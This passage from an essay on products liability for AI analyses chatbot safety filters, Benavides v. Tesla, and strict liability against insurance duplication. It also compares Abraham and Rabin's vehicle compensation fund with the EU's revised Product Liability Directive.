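This is arguably a better description of how filters work. A typical filter scores each answer for how dangerous it appears and blocks answers above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones. A developer that chooses a cut-off knows that some dangerous answers will get through, so a miss hardly departs from its plan.

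The usual reasoning behind the malfunction doctrine supports the same conclusion. One dangerous answer, unlike an exploding bottle, is weak evidence of a defect in a filter that everyone knows to be imperfect.

Plaintiffs' lawyers still have good reason to argue for the literal reading, because under it they would not have to prove that a safer design was possible. If the company advertised that its filter "blocks harmful content", they could use the advertisement as evidence of what the company intended. The perfection tax is a plausible risk, but the Third Restatement's wording does not make it inevitable.

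### The dispute over section 402A

Geistfeld set out the warranty reading in 2021 in *Strict Products Liability 2.0*, an article about products liability in general, and did not devise it to solve this problem. The article came four years after his article on autonomous vehicles and five years before the perfection-tax paper. Gregory Keating, who reviewed it for the online journal Jotwell in 2022, was convinced by its claims that the consumer expectations test came from warranty law and that the Third Restatement dropped the test because academics disliked it.

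George Priest offered a rival history in 1989, arguing that section 402A's drafters intended strict liability only for what lawyers now call manufacturing defects. In his account, they meant to leave design and warnings to negligence, and later courts departed from that plan. If Priest is right, the Third Restatement's use of negligence principles for design is closer to the original plan than Geistfeld's warranty is.

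Priest had some evidence for this. Most of the cases behind section 402A concerned contaminated food, which is much like a cola bottle with a crack in it. But Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, reread the articles Priest relied on and concluded that the scholars behind section 402A knew that products could have dangerous designs. They paid little attention to the source of a defect because they were mainly trying to remove the contract rules that kept injured people from suing. In Green's account, they cared about how a product performed, so a gun that goes off while its owner is holding it and has not touched the trigger is defective, and nobody has to find out why it fired.

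Green also reports that Aaron Twerski, one of the Third Restatement's two Reporters, repeated Priest's claim at a symposium and later disavowed it. Green's argument seems stronger, because the authors wrote so little about kinds of defect that it is hard to show they deliberately excluded design defects.

The history supports only part of Geistfeld's case. Green agrees with Priest that nobody expected section 402A to settle how safe a design should be, and whether a 90% filter is good enough is that kind of question. Green also tries to show that the two restatements are consistent on design defects, whereas Geistfeld thinks the later one rests on a misreading of the earlier one. And some of the scholars Green discusses wanted more liability than Geistfeld does. Fleming James thought an industry should compensate people injured by the unexpected dangers of a valuable new product. Page Keeton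 accepted that it might be sound policy to make sellers pay for injuries from whiskey and cigarettes.

The official commentary to section 402A is closer to Geistfeld's view. It says that good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk, since people expect that danger, but that whiskey contaminated with fusel oil is, since they don't expect the danger from the oil.

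### Can a company warn its way out of safety?

If a warning lowers expectations, a company might prefer writing warnings to improving its product. In Keating's account of the 2021 article, Geistfeld answers that an obvious danger can still be a defect. Some well-informed people accept the obvious danger of a motorcycle, but buyers accept a car without an airbag, which may be just as obvious a danger, only because nobody offers them a safer car. The legal test should be what a well-informed consumer would want, which requires weighing costs against risks.

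A warning about the chatbot filter would therefore defeat the malfunction claim but not a design claim. Suppose a better filter would cost an extra $200,000 a year and reduce the remaining poisonings from ten to two. It would prevent $800,000 of harm, so the existing design is defective whatever the warning said. But the victim now has to prove that the better filter existed, and the evidence is probably in the developer's files. In theory the company owes the same level of safety with or without a warning, but in practice a warning could save it a lot of money. The effect is greater for vehicles, because the warning completes the manufacturer's protection from liability when its fleet meets the twice-as-safe standard.

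Much therefore depends on what counts as an adequate warning. A line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes gives users no idea whether the filter misses one dangerous answer in ten or one in a million. Car buyers could at least judge the size of the risk from Geistfeld's premium. Chatbots have no equivalent figure, and a distressed teenager may not take in even a precise warning.

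Keating objects instead that well-informed consumers do not all want the same amount of safety, so asking what they would want may only reproduce the disagreement that the court has to settle. A parent might want a filter that blocks most questions about chemicals, while a chemistry teacher would find it useless. Keating also doubts that a single test can replace the risk-utility and consumer expectations tests. In *Denny v. Ford*, a high, narrow sport utility vehicle passed the risk-utility test because its shape suited off-road driving. It failed the consumer expectations test because it was surprisingly unstable on slick pavement, and the seller was liable. If courts keep the tests separate in this way, an AI company could be liable under the consumer expectations test even if its product passes the risk-utility test.

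### People who never see the warning

A pedestrian does not buy the car or see its insurance premium. Section 402A protects "the ultimate user or consumer", and the ALI took no position on whether it covered anyone else. Courts later extended strict liability to bystanders, but a test based on what a well-informed buyer would want still gives no direct weight to bystanders' safety.

Geistfeld deals with this through a separate duty in negligence, which requires the manufacturer to treat consumers and bystanders equally when it designs the vehicle and its operating system. Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of its software over 100 million miles each, and all the injuries are equally serious.

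| | Passengers injured | Pedestrians injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Version B | 50 | 70 | 120 |

Buyers who thought only of themselves would prefer Version B. A manufacturer that chose it for that reason would breach the duty by protecting ten passengers at the expense of thirty pedestrians. A pedestrian could show this from the test results without any explanation of how the software makes decisions.

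The duty of equal concern does not guarantee compensation. If the manufacturer chose Version A and met Geistfeld's other requirements, the 40 injured pedestrians would have no claim against it for crashes in which the vehicle worked properly. They would be in the same legal position as the passengers, although the passengers were warned and chose to ride.

Some chatbot risks threaten only bystanders, who may never have used the chatbot. A user who asks for help with a bioweapon wants the filter to fail, so telling that user its failure rate protects nobody and might encourage another attempt. Users' expectations are therefore a poor standard for judging such a filter. Geistfeld wrote the equal-treatment duty for vehicles, but a similar duty here would require the developer to count the victims' safety in full when designing the filter, which would be much more useful than a warning.

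## Who should pay, and why Geistfeld opposes strict liability for every AI-caused harm

When a car has no human driver, Geistfeld holds the manufacturer responsible for any failure in the driving, because the passenger only chose a destination. When a person still has to watch the road, Geistfeld relies on the ordinary liability rules. A Florida jury has since applied those rules to a fatal crash.

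### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was injured.

In August 2025 the jury found that the car was defective and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash, according to Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla therefore owed roughly a third of the victims' losses of about $129 million. Stempel's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks this down as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive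 damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

The case mostly supports Geistfeld. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used better radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla replied that Autopilot only assists the driver, and that the company warns every owner to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. A jury could weigh those arguments without knowing how the software reached any decision.

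But the victims waited more than six years for a verdict, and it is not final. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber filed a brief in July asking the court to reject any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), opposes the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Electrek reports that the Florida attorney general's office has also backed Tesla. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

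If the appeals court overturns only the punitive damages, Tesla will still owe $42.6 million. If it decides that Tesla had no duty to add better sensors, victims of similar crashes may have only the driver to sue, and few drivers have enough insurance to cover losses this large.

### The layers of an AI system

McGee was using Tesla's system, and the jury gave him two-thirds of the blame. The ALI project has not yet dealt with the liability of AI users in general. Geistfeld told the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast that the drafters had left that for "round two" and were concentrating on the companies that supply AI.

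Even among those companies, responsibility is hard to allocate. In an ordinary supply chain, one company makes the brakes, another assembles the car and a dealer sells it. Companies instead build AI in layers, with the base model at the bottom. Geistfeld calls these layers a system stack, and he would match each company's duties to what it controls.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. The base model may have learned the wrong dose, the company that adapted it for pharmacies may have removed a filter, or the pharmacy may have ignored a week of complaints. Holding each company liable only for its own failure is fair to the companies, but the customer then has to find out which failure caused the bad advice, without being able to see what happened at any of them. The buyer of a car with defective brakes is usually better off, because most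 states let the buyer sue the manufacturer or the dealer, who can then try to recover the money from the brake supplier. The drafters will have to decide whether people injured by AI get the same advantage.

David Vladeck would make the manufacturer of a driverless car and the makers of its parts jointly liable for every injury the car causes. Abraham and Rabin think this is unnecessary, because a carmaker can agree by contract in advance how much its suppliers will contribute. That is realistic for a carmaker, but a small pharmacy has little chance of negotiating such a contract with a large AI developer.

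### Paying twice for the same injury

Many tort scholars favour strict enterprise liability for AI because it would spare the customer from having to prove a defect. Anat Lior also supports strict liability. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen, and in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she says she thinks nobody knows where to draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable harms with AI.

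Supporters also argue on economic grounds that a company required to pay for every injury has good reason to prevent the ones it can, and that its liability insurance will compensate the people it still injures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, grants that strict liability might make products safer but objects to the cost of the insurance.

Many injured people already have first-party insurance, such as health insurance, which they buy to cover their own losses. If a driverless car breaks someone's leg, the health insurer pays the hospital whether or not the carmaker is liable. If the carmaker is liable, its insurance covers the same bill again. The carmaker adds the cost of that insurance to the price of its cars, so its customers pay for two policies against the same injury.

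A defect-based rule also causes some of this duplication, but only when a claim succeeds or the company settles. Strict enterprise liability would extend the duplication to every injury. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability helps the people it is meant to protect only if the gain in safety is worth more than the added cost of insurance.

In an invented example, a product injures 1% of its users, and each injury costs $100,000. Health insurance covers the whole loss, and under the existing rules nobody can prove a defect. The law then changes to strict liability, the manufacturer takes more care, and the risk falls to 0.9%. The reduction in risk is worth $100 per user. But liability insurance pays out an average of $900 per user, and lawyers, claims staff and other overhead add another 50%, or $450. The manufacturer raises its price by $1,350. Even if users count the $900 as money they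 get back, they pay $450 for a safety improvement worth $100.

The $350 figure may understate the loss under strict liability, because the $900 goes to people whose bills someone has already paid. Few people would choose to pay for that second payment. If it is worth nothing to them, they lose the full $1,250.

On the generous assumption, strict liability breaks even in this example when it cuts the number of injuries by a third, which is also overhead's share of the total cost of the liability insurance. The two fractions are always equal as long as victims receive nothing under the existing rules.

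Abraham and Rabin cite old estimates of overhead in car accident cases. James Kakalik and Nicholas Pace of RAND reported in 1986 that injured people received 52% of the money spent on their claims. Stephen Carroll and colleagues, also at RAND, estimated in 1991 that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs from 33% to 26%. The table applies these percentages to the $900 payout.

| | Overhead as a share of total cost | Overhead per user | Cut in injuries needed to break even |
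|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault system, 1991 estimate | 26% | $316 | 26% |
| Invented example | 33% | $450 | 33% |
| Car accident claims, 1986 figures | 48% | $831 | 48% |

A 10% cut in injuries is too small in every row. But the 10% is also invented, and Geistfeld's argument depends heavily on the true figure. If opacity does defeat most claims, AI companies now have little to fear from tort law, and strict liability could change their behaviour a lot. If they are already careful because of regulation or their reputations, strict liability would change their behaviour less.

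### When strict liability would be worth the cost

The example assumes that health insurance covers the whole loss, which is often untrue. Health insurance doesn't replace wages, and Abraham and Rabin point out that few Americans have private disability insurance against a large, long-term loss of earnings. A thirty-year-old who can never work again may lose far more in wages than in medical bills. For that person, liability insurance covers lost wages that other insurance doesn't, and people are often willing to pay the overhead on insurance against a ruinous loss. Geistfeld's argument is therefore much stronger for a broken leg than for a permanent disability.

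The argument is also weaker for bystanders, because a pedestrian who never buys or rides in a driverless car would receive the compensation without paying the higher price.

Alternatively, health insurers could recover from the liable company what they have paid. If they passed the savings on to their customers, health insurance premiums in the example would fall by $900, and nobody would be paid twice for the same injury. But the $450 of overhead would remain, so the rule would still cost more than the $100 it saves.

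Reimbursement could still determine whether strict liability benefits users in a closer case. If strict liability cut injuries by half, the safety gain would be $500, the liability payout $500 and overhead $250. Users would be $250 better off with full reimbursement, but $250 worse off without it if the second payment was worth nothing to them.

Some of Geistfeld's argument counts against products liability in general. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued more broadly that for widely sold products, the legal expenses and price distortions may outweigh the benefits. Geistfeld, however, accepts strict liability for malfunctions, even though it also duplicates health insurance. As Keating explains in Jotwell, he does so because it makes manufacturers keep up the quality control that buyers cannot check. Because this reason concerns safety, it is consistent with the insurance argument. But Keating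 objects that some existing strict liability rests on the idea that an enterprise should bear the costs of its activity. If so, strict enterprise liability departs less from existing law than Geistfeld suggests.

### Will insurers cover AI?

All of this assumes that AI companies can buy liability insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that this may become harder. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) discusses how companies will cover their losses, and cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to show how large those losses can be.

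Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Several existing kinds of policy already cover AI harms without mentioning AI, which they call "silent" insurance. They predict that policies written specifically for AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They would also consider each kind of loss separately, since a huge copyright settlement is of little use to an insurer estimating the cost of physical injuries.

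Their optimism that companies will be able to buy the insurance seems reasonable, but it does not answer Geistfeld's argument that consumers will pay for cover they already have. A thriving market in AI insurance would not by itself prevent that.

Insurers tend to charge extra for risks they know little about, and that extra charge should shrink as they collect data. CSIS adds that insurers can make products safer by offering lower premiums to companies with good safety practices. Both effects would make strict liability easier to justify under Geistfeld's calculation.

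### Abraham and Rabin's fund

Abraham and Rabin propose the best alternative for vehicles. Congress would create a national fund, and manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay for it. The fund would compensate almost anyone whose bodily injury arose from the operation of such a vehicle, even if the vehicle wasn't defective. It would start once about a quarter of registered vehicles could drive without a human ready to take over. Until then, Abraham and Rabin, too, would keep the existing tort rules. Rabin says in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* that the plan remains theoretical for now.

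The fund would pay medical bills, apart from small charges like those in a good health insurance policy, and up to $1 million in lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from certain lasting injuries, and up to $1 million for a death. Victims would claim through the vehicle owner's car insurer. In return, they would give up the right to sue the manufacturer over a defect, although they could still seek punitive damages where state law allowed. They could also sue an outsider, such as a hacker who caused the crash.

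The best argument for the fund concerns crashes that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Suppose one car's communication system fails, another car collides with it, and no available technology would have prevented the collision. Neither design is defective, so a defect-based rule gives the manufacturers little reason to look for a solution. The fund would eventually base each manufacturer's contribution on its own record of injuries, so a manufacturer that found a solution would save money.

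Abraham and Rabin doubt that insurance premiums paid by vehicle owners would have the same effect. Owners do not control the driving, and their premiums would influence the design only if buyers compared premiums before choosing a car and the manufacturer worked out why it was losing sales. Geistfeld's proposal to disclose the premium before the sale would make the comparison easier, but the effect on the manufacturer would still be indirect.

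They also think his twice-as-safe standard is too lenient. They cite forecasts that automated vehicles will prevent 80% to 90% of accidents. A fleet that prevented only half would meet his standard but have two and a half to five times as many accidents as forecast. They add that courts do not excuse a badly designed chainsaw guard just because the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld, however, intended the standard for a transitional period and expected a different baseline once autonomous vehicles became normal.

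The fund would deal with much of the duplication, because health insurers that had paid a victim's bills could recover the money from it. Abraham and Rabin considered making health insurance pay first, which would be simpler to run. They rejected this because it would reduce what manufacturers pay for accidents and so weaken their incentive to prevent them.

The fund would still have overhead, but it would save some of the money that people now spend arguing about defects. It would also cover lost wages and protect pedestrians, the two areas where Geistfeld's argument is weakest. If its overhead is low, the fund looks better than his approach for a road system with many automated vehicles.

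It would be hard to copy for chatbots. A car crash is visible, and it is usually clear which vehicles were involved. A fund that paid without proof of a defect would still have to decide whether an injury arose from a conversation three weeks earlier, which is much harder to establish.

### The European alternatives

Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, proposes strict liability for a wider range of technology. The rule would cover high-risk AI systems and make a single party responsible to the victim. If the chatbot counted as high-risk, the pharmacy customer would know whom to sue, and the companies could argue among themselves about who should bear the cost. Companies would also have one rule across the European Union instead of a different one in each country.

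The insurance argument has less force in some European countries. In Germany, for example, a public health insurer that pays for treatment takes over the patient's claim for those costs against the liable company. Deciding which systems to include may be harder. If "high-risk" means what it does in the EU's AI Act, it covers software that screens job applicants, which rarely injures anyone, but leaves out most general-purpose chatbots.

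The EU has not adopted Bertolini's proposal. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, still requires a defect but makes it easier to prove. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely, and if proof is excessively difficult despite the evidence the company has disclosed, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's introductory text gives the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such a difficulty. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

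This would help the pharmacy customer, who could point to the dangerous answer without explaining how the model works. It would do little for a crash victim who has only fleet data, if the better software probably would not have prevented the crash.

The directive also makes companies jointly liable when they are responsible for the same damage, so the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them without working out each company's share. A company can be liable for a defective component, including software.

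An American court could adopt a similar presumption as one of Geistfeld's targeted rules. It would duplicate less insurance than strict enterprise liability, because a claimant would still need some evidence of a defect and the company could still disprove it. Much would depend on what judges accepted as "likely". If they inferred a likely defect from every unexplained injury, and companies could not explain their systems well enough to rebut the presumption, the result would be close to the strict enterprise liability that Geistfeld opposes.
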